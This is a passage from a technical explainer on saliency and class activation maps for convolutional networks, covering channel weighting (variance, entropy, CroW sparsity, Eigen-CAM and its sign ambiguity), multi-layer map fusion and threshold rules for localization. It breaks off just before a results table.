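A flat feature map has zero variance, which is sensible because it can't help to locate anything. Suppose that a channel has a fixed value a at a share Q of the positions and is zero elsewhere. Its variance is a²Q(1 − Q), which is largest when the channel is active over half of the image. On a 7 by 7 grid, such a channel gets about 12 times the weight of an equally strong channel that is active at one position. A channel that covers a tenth of the image gets the same weight as one that covers nine tenths. Differences in scale matter even more than with the mean, since outputs ten times larger contribute a thousand times as much. Using the standard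 deviation reduces this to a hundred times as much.

To compute the entropy, divide each activation by the total of its feature map, so that the map becomes a probability distribution $p_{ij}$ over positions:

$$H_k = -\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

The entropy ranges from zero, when all the activation is at one position, to 5.6 bits on a 7 by 7 grid, when it is spread evenly. It doesn't depend on the strength of the activation, so a faint response gets the same weight as a strong one with the same pattern. The designer also has to choose between weighting by entropy, which favours widespread features, and weighting by the shortfall from the maximum entropy, which favours concentrated ones. In the example, the shortfall is 0.58 for channel 1 and 1.58 for channel 2. This gives a map of (2.3, 2.3, 3.2), which reverses the ranking of the positions.

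These four weights are plausible proposals more than established methods. Mundhenk and colleagues tested means, standard deviations and entropies, but they computed them across the channels at each position, and their ranking may not hold for statistics computed across positions. Eshghi and colleagues include Eigen-CAM in their list of representative gradient-free methods, but no method that weights a channel by its variance or entropy. Their review covers selected publishers, so such a method may exist elsewhere. Published experiments have, however, tested the sparsity weight and the first singular vector.

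### The sparsity weight of CroW

The sparsity weight comes from image retrieval, the task of finding photographs of the same building or object in a large collection. A retrieval system reduces each image to a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and ranks images by how close their descriptors are to the query image's. Kalantidis, Mellina and Osindero (2015) introduced the sparsity weight in *Cross-dimensional Weighting for Aggregated Deep Convolutional Features*, as part of a method called CroW.

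They start from the share of positions at which a channel is active:

$$Q_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\left[A^k_{ij} > 0\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The channel weight is

$$w_k = \log\frac{K\varepsilon + \sum_{h=1}^{K} Q_h}{\varepsilon + Q_k}$$

The small constant ε keeps the fraction finite for a channel that is zero everywhere. Without ε, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the summed shares to the channel's own share. In the example, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1, so the weights are ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

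This formula is modeled on inverse document frequency, which search engines use to weight words. A word that occurs in nearly every document does little to distinguish them, so each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those that contain it. CroW treats positions as documents and channels as words. It counts positions within a single image, so a channel's weight depends on how rare it is in that image, not across the collection.

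For a channel whose activations are all either zero or one fixed value, the sparsity weight and the entropy shortfall differ only by the base of the logarithm and a constant that all channels share. That constant is zero in the example, so the two maps have the same proportions.

In a real layer the constant is large, which makes the weighting much milder. The summed shares equal the average number of channels active at a position. If a layer has 512 channels that are active at 30% of positions on average, the sum is about 154, and its logarithm, 5.0, is added to every weight. On a 7 by 7 grid, a channel active everywhere then has a weight of 5.0, and a channel active at one position has 8.9. The rarest channel counts less than twice as much as the most common one, whereas the two channels in the example differ by a factor of 2.7. The map therefore still depends mostly on how strong the activations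 are.

Kalantidis and colleagues wanted to boost rare features because a descriptor made by adding up activations already favours common ones. A feature that reliably appears just once in each photograph of a landmark could be valuable for recognising it. They also wanted to reduce burstiness, the tendency of repeated elements in an image to distort matching. A channel with low sparsity probably responds to such an element.

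As further support, they compared which channels were sparse in 55 photographs of 11 Paris landmarks. The patterns were highly correlated between photographs of the same landmark and less correlated between photographs of different landmarks. This is evidence that the pattern of sparsity identifies the landmark, but it doesn't show that the rarest channels carry most of the information.

CroW multiplies each activation by a sparsity weight for its channel and a weight for its position, then sums each channel over the whole image. The position weight is the unweighted sum of activations across channels at that position, rescaled and square-rooted. Because this sum doesn't include the sparsity weights, CroW itself never produces a sparsity-weighted saliency map. The position weight tends to be high where many channels are active, whereas SMOE Scale gives higher scores to positions where many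 channels are inactive.

The experiments used the last pooling layer of VGG16, a 16-layer classifier. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), which is 1 if every correct image ranks above every wrong one. "Plain" is the same method with equal weights.

| Numbers in the descriptor | Paris: plain | Paris: CroW | Oxford: plain | Oxford: CroW | Holidays: plain | Holidays: CroW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
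| 512 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.697 | 0.708 | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| 256 | 0.739 | 0.765 | 0.667 | 0.684 | 0.815 | 0.851 |

CroW gains about one point with the full descriptor and between two and four points when the descriptor is half as long. On Paris, the gain grows to almost five points with a 128-dimensional descriptor. But this comparison adds both kinds of weight at once, so we can't tell from it what sparsity contributes. Kalantidis and colleagues plotted the separate effects for Paris, where compression degraded the version with only the sparsity weight more than the others. They suggest this is because the sparsity weights take all channels into account, while compression discards many dimensions. The larger gains for short descriptors therefore probably come from the position weight.

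### Feature saliency

In *Unsupervised object discovery for instance recognition*, Siméoni, Iscen and colleagues (2017) use the sparsity weight to make a saliency map. They weight each feature map before summing the channels, as in CAM, then apply CroW's rescaling and call the result feature saliency. It needs no classifier weights and works at any convolutional layer.

Siméoni and colleagues wanted to find objects in a collection of images without labels or bounding boxes. An algorithm fits rectangles to the bright parts of each map, starting with a small region at every position and merging or dropping regions until few remain. On a photograph of Magdalen Tower in Oxford, it left four regions on the building and six on background objects. The background regions were less salient, but they concluded that feature saliency alone could not remove them.

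They therefore added a comparison across the collection, in four steps:

- The network's activations give each region a descriptor.
- A graph links regions that are among each other's nearest neighbours.
- Each region gets a centrality score, which is high if it has many well-connected neighbours.
- Each position in an image gets a new score from the centrality of the regions that resemble it, multiplied by a power of its own feature saliency.

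The new map, called object saliency, is bright where a pattern in the image recurs in the collection. A wall or tree can be salient in one photograph but gets a low score if nothing similar is central to the graph.

Siméoni and colleagues tested both maps by building image descriptors from the regions found on them and measuring retrieval. They used a VGG network further trained for retrieval, so the procedure is label-free only in that it needs no annotations for the new collection. Instre contains about 27,000 images, mostly of small objects in cluttered scenes. The larger Oxford test adds 100,000 unrelated photographs. "Expanded" searches use the best matches to extend the query. Scores are mAP in percent.

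| Source of the descriptor | Instre | Oxford | Oxford, larger | Instre, expanded | Oxford, expanded | Oxford, larger, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 48.5 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| Uniform grid of regions | 47.7 | 77.7 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| Feature saliency | 48.4 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 89.8 | 87.9 |
| Object saliency | 50.1 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 90.4 | 88.0 |

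Without expansion, feature saliency is within a point of the uniform grid on every dataset and never beats the whole image. With expansion, it gains about four to five points over the grid on the Oxford tests but only 0.9 on Instre. Siméoni and colleagues tuned the detection settings on Oxford with expansion, which may explain part of the larger gains there. Object saliency beats the grid by 2.4 points on Instre with or without expansion. This is better evidence for the comparison across the collection than for the channel statistic.

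The exponents also suggest that feature saliency is noisy. The researchers raised it to the fifth power to suppress clutter, whereas squaring was enough for object saliency. They did not compare against a version with equal channel weights, so these results don't show how much sparsity itself contributes either.

### Eigen-CAM as a channel weighting

Eigen-CAM (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) derives all the weights jointly from how the channels activate together, whereas a sparsity weight depends almost entirely on its own channel. Muhammad and Yeasin assume that training preserves the relevant features of an image and smooths out the rest, so that the relevant features lie along the layer's main direction of variation. They also wanted a map that would still be useful after a misclassification. Methods that work backwards from a class score depend on the classifier's decision, even when the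 convolutional layers have detected the right object.

The method begins by flattening the layer into a matrix X with one row per position and one column per channel. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), a recent application, describes this step for a layer with 512 channels. Singular value decomposition then factors the matrix as

$$X = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

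where the columns of U and V are unit vectors at right angles to one another and Σ holds the singular values, from largest to smallest. The columns of V, called right singular vectors, have one entry per channel. Eigen-CAM takes the first of them, $v_1$, and projects each row of X onto it:

$$L = Xv_1, \qquad L_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{1k}A^k_{ij}$$

The second expression is the usual weighted sum, with $w_k = v_{1k}$. Eigen-CAM therefore fits the general formula for class activation maps algebraically, although *MetaCAM* (2023) describes it as departing from that formula. Its weights do not depend on a class, however. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) accordingly notes that Eigen-CAM's map does not reflect how much each region contributed to the prediction.

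Among all unit vectors, $v_1$ gives the map with the largest sum of squares. Its entries satisfy

$$v_{1k} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}L_{ij}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. A channel's weight is therefore proportional to its overlap with the finished map. Channels get large weights if they are strong and fire where other strong channels fire.

This formula also links Eigen-CAM to mean weighting. A program can find $v_1$ by starting with a flat map, weighting each channel by its overlap with that map, summing the weighted channels into a new map, and repeating. A channel's overlap with a flat map is its total activation, so the first round produces the mean-weighted map. In the example, the first two positions are 8 times as bright as the third after one round, 64 times after two and 512 times after three, so channel 2 vanishes from the map in the limit.

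The same calculation without repetition uses the matrix

$$X^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix}32 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

whose main direction is (1, 0). The zeros off the diagonal mean that the channels never fire together, so the stronger one takes all the weight. The two channels of the toy layer used earlier for Grad-CAM do overlap, at the top left, and their weights are 0.89 and 0.45.

Eigen-CAM thus favours large, strong patterns that many channels share. If a photograph contains a building and a small bird, the building may determine $v_1$ even if the network classifies the image as a bird. The remaining singular vectors can recover what $v_1$ leaves out. Muhammad and Yeasin show two photographs in which the second component highlights different objects from the first. In the example, the second component is channel 2. However, choosing between components requires information beyond the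 activation statistic.

This weight has been tested more directly as a saliency map than the others in the table. Muhammad and Yeasin used it to draw boxes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reported lower errors than Grad-CAM on all five networks they tried. Omae and Takahashi counted 545 citations of the method by July 2025, compared with about 31,000 for Grad-CAM. Its applications include medical images and locating faults in power grids.

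### Centring and the sign of the map

Activations are non-negative after ReLU, so $v_1$ can always be chosen with no negative entries. If a candidate vector has entries of both signs, the contributions of its positive and negative channels partly cancel wherever both are active. Replacing every entry with its absolute value keeps the vector's length at 1 and never reduces the map's magnitude at any position, so the sum of squares that $v_1$ maximises can't fall.

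Software may still return the negative of this vector, because the decomposition remains correct when the signs of both $v_1$ and the matching column of U are reversed. With the negative vector, every value in the map is zero or below, so a program that clips negative values draws a blank picture.

Principal component analysis normally includes centring, which here means subtracting each channel's spatial mean before the decomposition. Muhammad and Yeasin describe their result as a principal component but do not mention this step. The difference matters because common code does centre the data. AiTLAS, a toolbox for Earth observation, contains code based on pytorch-grad-cam, a popular library of these methods. Its projection function subtracts the channel means because, according to a comment in the code, the image otherwise comes out negative. Hugging Face's *eigen_cam.py*, a copy of the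 library's Eigen-CAM class, computes the map using a projection function with the same name as the one in AiTLAS.

Centring prevents the blank picture but does not determine the sign. The values of a centred map add up to zero, so unless the layer is flat, some are positive and remain after clipping. But the vector can now have entries of both signs, and the part of the image that ends up positive depends on which sign the software returns for the vector.

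In the example, the channel means are 2.67 and 0.67. Subtracting them leaves the rows (1.33, −0.67), (1.33, −0.67) and (−2.67, 1.33), which all lie along one line. The two possible results are:

| Direction | Centred map | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| (0.89, −0.45) | 1.5, 1.5, −3.0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| (−0.89, 0.45) | −1.5, −1.5, 3.0 | 0, 0, 3.0 |

The two clipped maps share no bright positions. In the second map, 2.4 of the 3.0 brightness at the third position comes from channel 1 being inactive there.

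*Seg-Eigen-CAM* (Chung and Ying, 2025) identifies this ambiguity as a source of unstable explanations, especially in scenes with several kinds of object. It proposes flipping all the signs in the map if the most negative value is larger in magnitude than the most positive one. The method is for networks that label every pixel, and it multiplies the activations by the absolute values of gradients before the decomposition, so it doesn't use activation statistics alone. However, the sign rule could apply to any version of Eigen-CAM.

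If the activations are non-negative and uncentred, the rule always works because the whole map has one sign. If the data are centred, the rule selects whichever side lies further from the average. This is reasonable for a small, strongly activated object on a weakly activated background. But when an object fills most of the frame, the background can lie further from the average, and the rule then highlights the background. This happens in the example, where the rule selects the third position.

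Another way to remove the sign is to take the absolute value of the projection, as Hugging Face's *ablation layer* does in an experimental function for finding regions worth ablating. This makes positions bright if they are far from average in either direction, so a region with unusually little activation can look important. For a saliency map, it is simpler to leave the data uncentred and flip $v_1$ if its entries are negative. Otherwise, studies that follow the published formula and studies that use the library may report results for two different maps, both called Eigen-CAM.

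### Weights based on feature distributions

The statistics so far describe activations within one image, but recent work has also used the distribution of features over many images. Li and Hassanzadeh (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, combine feature distribution analysis with feature decomposition. They argue that class activation maps mostly show where objects are and miss other information about the network and the influence of its dataset. They applied the analysis to one dataset of handwritten digits, two of natural images and five of medical images, ranging from skin photographs to MRI scans.

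Their evaluation correlated the average level of the class activation maps with the class scores, and all the correlations were very close to 100%. For CAM, this is nearly guaranteed, because the average of the unclipped map equals the class score apart from a constant bias. A high correlation confirms that the calculation is consistent with the network, but it is not evidence that distribution-based channel weights would locate objects better.

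*DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) uses the data distribution to decide which features explain an output. Its motivating example is a student who fails based on reading and writing scores. The decision is more sensitive to writing, so a method like Grad-CAM gives writing more importance. But this student writes as well as the average student who passes and scores lower in reading. Comparing the student with those who passed therefore identifies reading as the better explanation. The comparison works because the data are already divided into students who passed and students who failed, so the choice of reference group supplies the class information.

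## Combining the maps of several layers

A map from a single layer is no finer than that layer's grid. In ResNet-50, each grid cell covers 2 by 2 pixels of the image at the first layer and 32 by 32 at the last. Early layers therefore give finer maps, but their filters match edges, colours and textures, which are as common in the background as on the object. Merging maps from several layers is an attempt to take the object's outlines from the early layers and its location from the late ones.

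*Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* (2019) reports that in ResNet-101, maps from low layers traced edges well but were noisy, while maps from high layers were blurred but better placed. In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied Grad-CAM at the end of each of VGG16's five stages and compared the maps with the object masks of PASCAL VOC 2012. The mean IoU was 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7%, 14.0% and 25.3% from the first stage to the last. SMOE Scale also improves with depth. Its combined margin over a random mask in the keeping and removal tests on ImageNet was 0.19, 0.17, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.65 from the first layer to the last.

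### Putting five maps on one scale

Mundhenk and colleagues compute one SMOE Scale map at the end of each grid size, just before the network shrinks the grid. The raw scores have different ranges in different layers, so the five maps need a common scale before a program can add them. For a score s in a map with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rescaled value is

$$\gamma(s) = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

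where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A score equal to the map's mean becomes 0.5. One standard deviation above the mean gives 0.84, one below gives 0.16, and two above gives 0.98. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges each map to the size of the image, and the merged map is the weighted average

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p=1}^{5} w_p\,\gamma_{p,ij}}{\sum_{p=1}^{5} w_p}$$

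with one weight $w_p$ per layer. The rescaling and merging take about 2 million operations on top of those for the statistic itself, and the whole procedure needs about 117 kilobytes of extra memory.

Because each map is measured against its own spread, the merged map loses the difference between strong and weak contrast. For example, if two maps both have a mean of 1 but have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, a score of 2 in the first and a score of 1.01 in the second both become 0.84. The second map is almost flat and its variation may be noise, but it affects the result as much as the first. Even a photograph of a blank wall gets bright regions, so brightness can't be compared between the merged maps of different images.

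Empty regions also stay fairly bright. If a 7 by 7 map is zero everywhere except in one cell, that cell is 6.9 standard deviations above the mean and becomes 1.00. The 48 empty cells are only 0.14 standard deviations below the mean and become 0.44.

Φ preserves the ranking within each map but can change the ranking in the merged map, because it caps strong peaks. For example, a position that is average in the first four maps and five standard deviations above average in the last has a mean of 1.0 standard deviations, while a position that is half a standard deviation above average in all five has a mean of 0.5. After the rescaling and with equal weights, the first position scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.69. The procedure favours moderate agreement between layers over one very strong response, unless the layer weights correct for this.

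### How much the layer weights matter

Mundhenk and colleagues expected maps from later layers to be more accurate, since the network has discarded more irrelevant information by that point. They compared equal weights, rule-of-thumb weights that rise from 1 to 5, and weights based on each layer's measured accuracy. For every weighting, they trained ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet images with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels kept (KAR), and again with the same shares removed (ROAR). The table gives the sum of the five accuracies in each test and the difference between the sums. The difference is zero for a random map, because keeping a random 10% of the pixels is the same as removing a random 90%.

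| Layer weights, first to last | Last layer's share | KAR sum (higher is better) | ROAR sum (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 3.62 | 2.46 | 1.15 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 33% | 3.62 | 2.34 | 1.28 |
| 0.18, 0.15, 0.37, 0.40, 0.72 | 40% | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |

Replacing equal weights with the rule of thumb gains 0.13, or about 1.3 percentage points for each of the ten retrained networks. Replacing the rule of thumb with measured weights gains only another 0.02, or 0.2 points per network, which could easily be chance. The measured weights are close to SMOE Scale's margins on ImageNet, so they were probably fitted to the dataset that the test uses, which would favor them. Giving late layers more weight therefore helps, but there is little reason to measure the accuracy of every layer first.

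The gain from weighting the late layers more heavily comes entirely from ROAR. With half of the pixels removed, accuracy fell to 52.85% with equal weights, 48.73% with the rule of thumb and 48.48% with measured weights. In KAR the three sums are almost the same, and when only the top 10% of pixels remained, equal weights did slightly better (66.13%) than the rule of thumb (65.76%) or the measured weights (65.44%). Heavier late layers help a map cover everything useful, but they don't improve its ranking of the top pixels.

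Merging also removes most of the difference between statistics. With measured weights, SMOE Scale and truncated normal entropy both score 1.30 and the standard deviation scores 1.29. Mundhenk and colleagues explain that SMOE Scale is strongest in the early layers, which these weights give less influence. That can account for only a small part of the similarity, because even with equal weights SMOE Scale leads truncated normal entropy by just 1.15 to 1.14.

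They did not run this test on the last layer's SMOE Scale map alone, so the scores show which way of merging is best but not whether merging is better than using one layer.

### Showing the layers in colour

A merged map hides which layers made a position bright. Mundhenk and colleagues therefore designed a colour display, which they call Layer Ordered Visualization of Information (LOVI). It turns the five rescaled values $s_1, \dots, s_5$ at each position into one colour:

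- **Hue** shows the layer around which the activity is centred. It is the average of the layers' hues, weighted by their values, where the first layer has a hue of 300° (violet) and the last has 0° (red).
- **Saturation** shows how concentrated the activity is. It is 1 minus the ratio of the other four values' average to the largest value.
- **Brightness** is the largest of the five values.

The saturation formula printed in the paper gives −0.2 when all five values are 1, although saturation should run from 0 to 1. The version above follows the paper's description in words. It gives these colours:

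| Values, first to last layer | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 150° | 0 | 0.9 | near white |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 242° | 0.89 | 0.9 | blue |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 150° | 0.89 | 0.9 | green |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 58° | 0.89 | 0.9 | yellow |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 150° | 0.67 | 0.9 | paler green |

Mundhenk and colleagues interpret blue and violet areas as patterns that activate early filters but that the network later discards. Yellow and red areas seem to be where the network combines the parts of an object, and white areas are possibly the most important features. These interpretations come from looking at examples, and no experiment tests them. The last row also shows a weakness of the display, which gives a position active in the first and last layers the same hue as one active only in the middle layer.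 Only the saturation distinguishes them.

### Feature spread and other layer weights

In *There and Back Again* (2020), Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues tested layer weights more widely, but on maps that use gradients. One of the methods they tested, linear approximation, multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds up the products over the channels. Another, their own selective NormGrad, takes the same products, discards the negative ones and computes the square root of the sum of squares.

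They weighted the layers in four ways:

- by feature spread, which is how much a layer's average activations differ from image to image
- by the accuracy of a simple linear classifier trained on that layer's activations
- in proportion to depth, which for five layers is the same as weights of 1 to 5
- equally

Feature spread measures how much a layer's activations vary across a dataset. To compute it, a program averages each channel over the positions of an image, measures how far the result lies from the average over all sampled images, and averages these distances. If a layer responded identically to images of every class, its spread would be zero and it could not help tell the classes apart.

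For each weighting, Rebuffi and colleagues merged the maps both by adding the weighted maps and by multiplying the maps together with the weights as exponents. Multiplication, which makes a position dark if any layer's map is close to zero there, usually worked better. They scored the results with the pointing game on PASCAL VOC07, using all images and then a difficult subset in which the object is small and other classes are present. The table gives their published gains over the best single layer, in percentage points, averaged across the two methods, the two ways of merging and the two sets of images.

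| Layer weights | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's accuracy | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Feature spread | 1.4 | −4.9 |
| Proportional to depth | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Feature spread is the best choice for ResNet-50 and by far the worst for VGG16. Rebuffi and colleagues found that in VGG16 the spread falls in the last two layers, even though the linear classifier's accuracy continues to rise. They attribute this to the scale of the activations, because a layer whose values are all small has a small spread, however well those values separate the classes. Dividing each layer's spread by its mean activation might solve the problem, but they did not test this.

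Weighting layers in proportion to their depth did nearly as well as weighting them by measured accuracy, and both methods improved on the best single layer in all 16 comparisons behind the table. Similarly, in the SMOE Scale results, weights that simply increased with depth gave most of the benefit.

The improvement depends on the saliency method, though. Of the nine methods Rebuffi and colleagues tried, only linear approximation and selective NormGrad improved for both networks and both sets of images. On the difficult images, the best merged version of linear approximation raised accuracy from 81.9% to 83.8% with ResNet-50 and from 74.5% to 77.4% with VGG16. Grad-CAM's accuracy with VGG16 fell from 86.6% to 80.6% on the full set.

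### Why Grad-CAM fails at early layers

At most layers of ResNet-50 before the last, Grad-CAM was less accurate than always pointing at the centre of the picture. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM averaging gradients over positions. Suppose an early channel detects fur and has an activation of 1 on both a dog and a cat. The gradient of the "dog" score might be 0.6 at the dog's position and −0.2 at the cat's. Linear approximation uses the separate gradient at each position, so it marks only the dog. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 0.2, so the dog and the cat become equally bright.

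At the last layer of ResNet-50, averaging a channel's gradient over positions loses no information because the gradient is the same at every position. The channels there also respond to more specific content than those in earlier layers, so a single weight per channel can separate the classes.

The segmentation tests by Dong and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding Grad-CAM's maps from all five stages lowered the mean IoU from 25.3% with the last stage alone to 21.6%. For Layer-CAM, which weights each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, adding all five stages raised it from 26.1% to 30.8%. But dropping the negative gradients before averaging was enough to prevent Grad-CAM's loss, and its score then rose from 26.2% to 26.9%. The cancellation between positive and negative gradients may therefore lower Grad-CAM's score more than the averaging itself does.

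Activation statistics avoid this cancellation. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that Layer-CAM accumulates gradient noise as it combines layers. *Poly-CAM* (2022) avoids this noise by merging activation maps from several layers without backpropagated gradients. Merging can sharpen the outlines of a class-blind map but does not make it class-specific.

*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also merges gradient maps. It computes Grad-CAM at every convolutional layer and weights each map by its layer's average channel weight, leaving out layers where that average is negative. To prevent a few layers from dominating, it caps the layer weights at a percentile that the user chooses. With DenseNet121 on part of PASCAL VOC 2012, the IoU was 46.8%, compared with 39.0% for Grad-CAM at the last layer. However, the 46.8% uses the best of 11 percentiles for each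 image, and finding the best one requires the correct mask, so the score is an upper limit on what a user could achieve by adjusting the setting.

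## Deciding which activations count as high

A saliency map assigns a number to each position. Converting the map into a region or bounding box requires a threshold above which values count as high, and so does deciding whether a filter "fired" on an image. Even with a good map, the box can cover the whole image if the threshold is too low, or only a single bright spot if it is too high.

Whether an activation counts as high also depends on what it is compared with. An activation of 3 may be the highest value in its own feature map and unusually high for its channel across a dataset, but far below the values of 50 that other channels reach in the same image.

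### Five threshold rules

Let $M_{ij}$ be the value of a map at position (i, j). Each rule sets a threshold τ and keeps the positions where $M_{ij} > \tau$. The most common rule uses a fraction of the map's maximum:

$$\tau = \theta \max_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

CAM uses this rule with a threshold of 20%, and Grad-CAM uses 15%. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) still uses it, with θ set to 0.35. The box then goes around the largest connected region that remains.

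SCDA (Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation), an image-retrieval method from 2017, uses the mean instead. It adds up all the feature maps without weights and keeps the positions where the sum is above its own average:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

The activation columns at those positions go into the image's descriptor, and the rest count as background.

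Otsu's method, an older technique from image processing, looks for the split that best separates the values into two groups. If a threshold puts a share $q_0$ of the values below it, with mean $\mu_0$, and a share $q_1$ above it, with mean $\mu_1$, the method picks the threshold that maximises

$$q_0\,q_1\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$$

Two related saliency methods apply this formula to different quantities. SISE applies it to the saliency map of a deeper layer and uses the resulting mask to remove background when merging that map with a shallower one. Ada-SISE applies it to the average gradients of the feature maps to decide which feature maps to use, so its threshold separates important feature maps from unimportant ones rather than high activations from low ones.

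A percentile can also replace the maximum. If $P_q(M)$ is the value below which q% of the map lies, the threshold is

$$\tau = \theta\,P_q(M)$$

The last rule looks beyond the image. Network Dissection, a method for labelling individual channels, gives each channel k its own threshold $T_k$, chosen so that only 0.5% of the channel's activations over a whole dataset exceed it:

$$P\left(A^k_{ij} > T_k\right) = 0.005$$

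The table compares the rules on a map with the ten values 10, 4, 4, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, before and after raising its peak from 10 to 30. The dataset threshold in the last row is an assumed value.

| Rule | Threshold, peak of 10 | Cells kept | Threshold, peak of 30 | Cells kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the maximum | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Otsu | between 4 and 10 | 1 | between 4 and 30 | 1 |
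| Half the 80th percentile | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Dataset threshold of 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |

A single stronger cell reduces the region from five cells to one under the first two rules. Otsu's method keeps only the peak in both cases. In the first map, it does so because isolating the peak scores 5.92, higher than the 5.29 for keeping the top five cells. If the peak were 9, the scores would be 4.55 and 4.84, and the method would keep five cells. Otsu's method works best when the values form two clear groups, but this map has a peak, a middle group and a low group.

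The percentile rule does not depend on the height of the peak, which can be a disadvantage. In a map with one cell at 10 and nine at 0.1, the 80th percentile is 0.1, so a cut at half that value keeps all ten cells. A cut at 20% of the maximum keeps only the peak, which is better if the object is small. The better rule therefore depends on whether a sharp peak marks the whole object or only its most distinctive part.

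Of the five thresholds, only the dataset threshold can reject every position in an image with uneven activations. This makes it suitable for deciding whether a feature is present, but when it rejects every position, there is no region to draw a box around.

### Why maps shrink to the most distinctive part

*Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) examines why boxes from CAM are often too small. Weakly supervised localization means finding objects with a network trained only on image labels. In a photograph of a monkey, for example, the map may cover only the head, because the head is enough to recognise the animal. Bae and colleagues traced the problem to the pooling layer, the negative weights and the threshold, and proposed a fix for each.

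Their argument about pooling starts from two channels that respond to a bird, one to its head and one to its body. The peaks of the two feature maps are similar, at around 60. But the head covers a smaller area, so global average pooling gives the head channel a mean of 2.5 and the body channel a mean of 9.9. If both features are equally useful for recognising the bird, training has to compensate with a larger weight for the head. In their example the weights are 0.04 and 0.01, so the contributions to the class score are almost equal:

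$$2.5 \times 0.04 = 0.100, \qquad 9.9 \times 0.01 = 0.099$$

The saliency map multiplies the same weights by the activations before pooling. The head then peaks at around 2.4 and the body at around 0.6. Where the two don't overlap, a threshold at 35% of the maximum removes the body completely.

Their remedy is thresholded average pooling, which averages only the activations above a fraction of the channel's maximum:

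$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\left[A^k_{ij} > \tau_k\right]A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\left[A^k_{ij} > \tau_k\right]}, \qquad \tau_k = \theta\max_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

For the ten values above, ordinary average pooling gives 2.7, max pooling gives 10, and this formula gives 5 with θ = 0.1. Bae and colleagues used 0.1 for VGG16 and MobileNetV1, and 0 for GoogLeNet and a variant of ResNet-50. They wanted to combine the precision of max pooling with the coverage of average pooling. Zhou and colleagues had preferred average pooling for CAM because its output rises when the network finds every distinctive part of an object, whereas the output of max pooling depends only on the strongest part.

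With θ = 0, the new pooled value is the channel's mean divided by $Q_k$, the share of non-zero positions that CroW uses for its sparsity weight. The class score of the retrained network, without its constant term, is therefore

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k \frac{w^c_k}{Q_k}A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The inner bracket is the contribution of each position, but Bae and colleagues leave out the division by $Q_k$ when they draw the map. Including it would make channels with small regions bright again. The map from the retrained network may therefore outline the bird better, but unlike CAM's map, it doesn't add up to the class score. In the original network, the head contributed more per position than the body, and CAM's map correctly reflected this.

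The second remedy, negative weight clamping, sets all negative channel weights to zero before adding up the feature maps:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k \max(w^c_k, 0)\,A^k_{ij}$$

Channels with negative weights can darken the object in the map because they don't fire only on the background. For example, a channel that responds to a cat's body has a negative weight for "dog", but it also responds to a dog's body. Bae and colleagues built separate maps from the positive and the negative weights and measured how much of each fell inside the annotated boxes. The two distributions were almost identical on both ImageNet and CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species.

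Clamping removes negative contributions before the channels are summed, whereas the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM acts on the finished sum. If positive channels contribute 0.5 at a position and negative ones −0.6, the ReLU gives zero, which darkens the map there, but clamping gives 0.5. The clamped map therefore omits evidence against the class. Channel weights taken from means, maxima or variances are never negative, so maps built from them avoid this darkening without clamping.

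For the third remedy, Bae and colleagues replaced the maximum with the 90th percentile and set the threshold to 35% of that value for all networks and datasets. In one illustration, a threshold based on the maximum kept 23% of a map with a sharp peak and 40% of a flatter one, while the percentile rule kept about 35% of both. This helps when objects are of similar size, but it also makes the regions for small and large objects more similar in area.

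### What each remedy contributes

The table gives their results for VGG16. A box counts as correct at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, and "class and box" also requires the right label.

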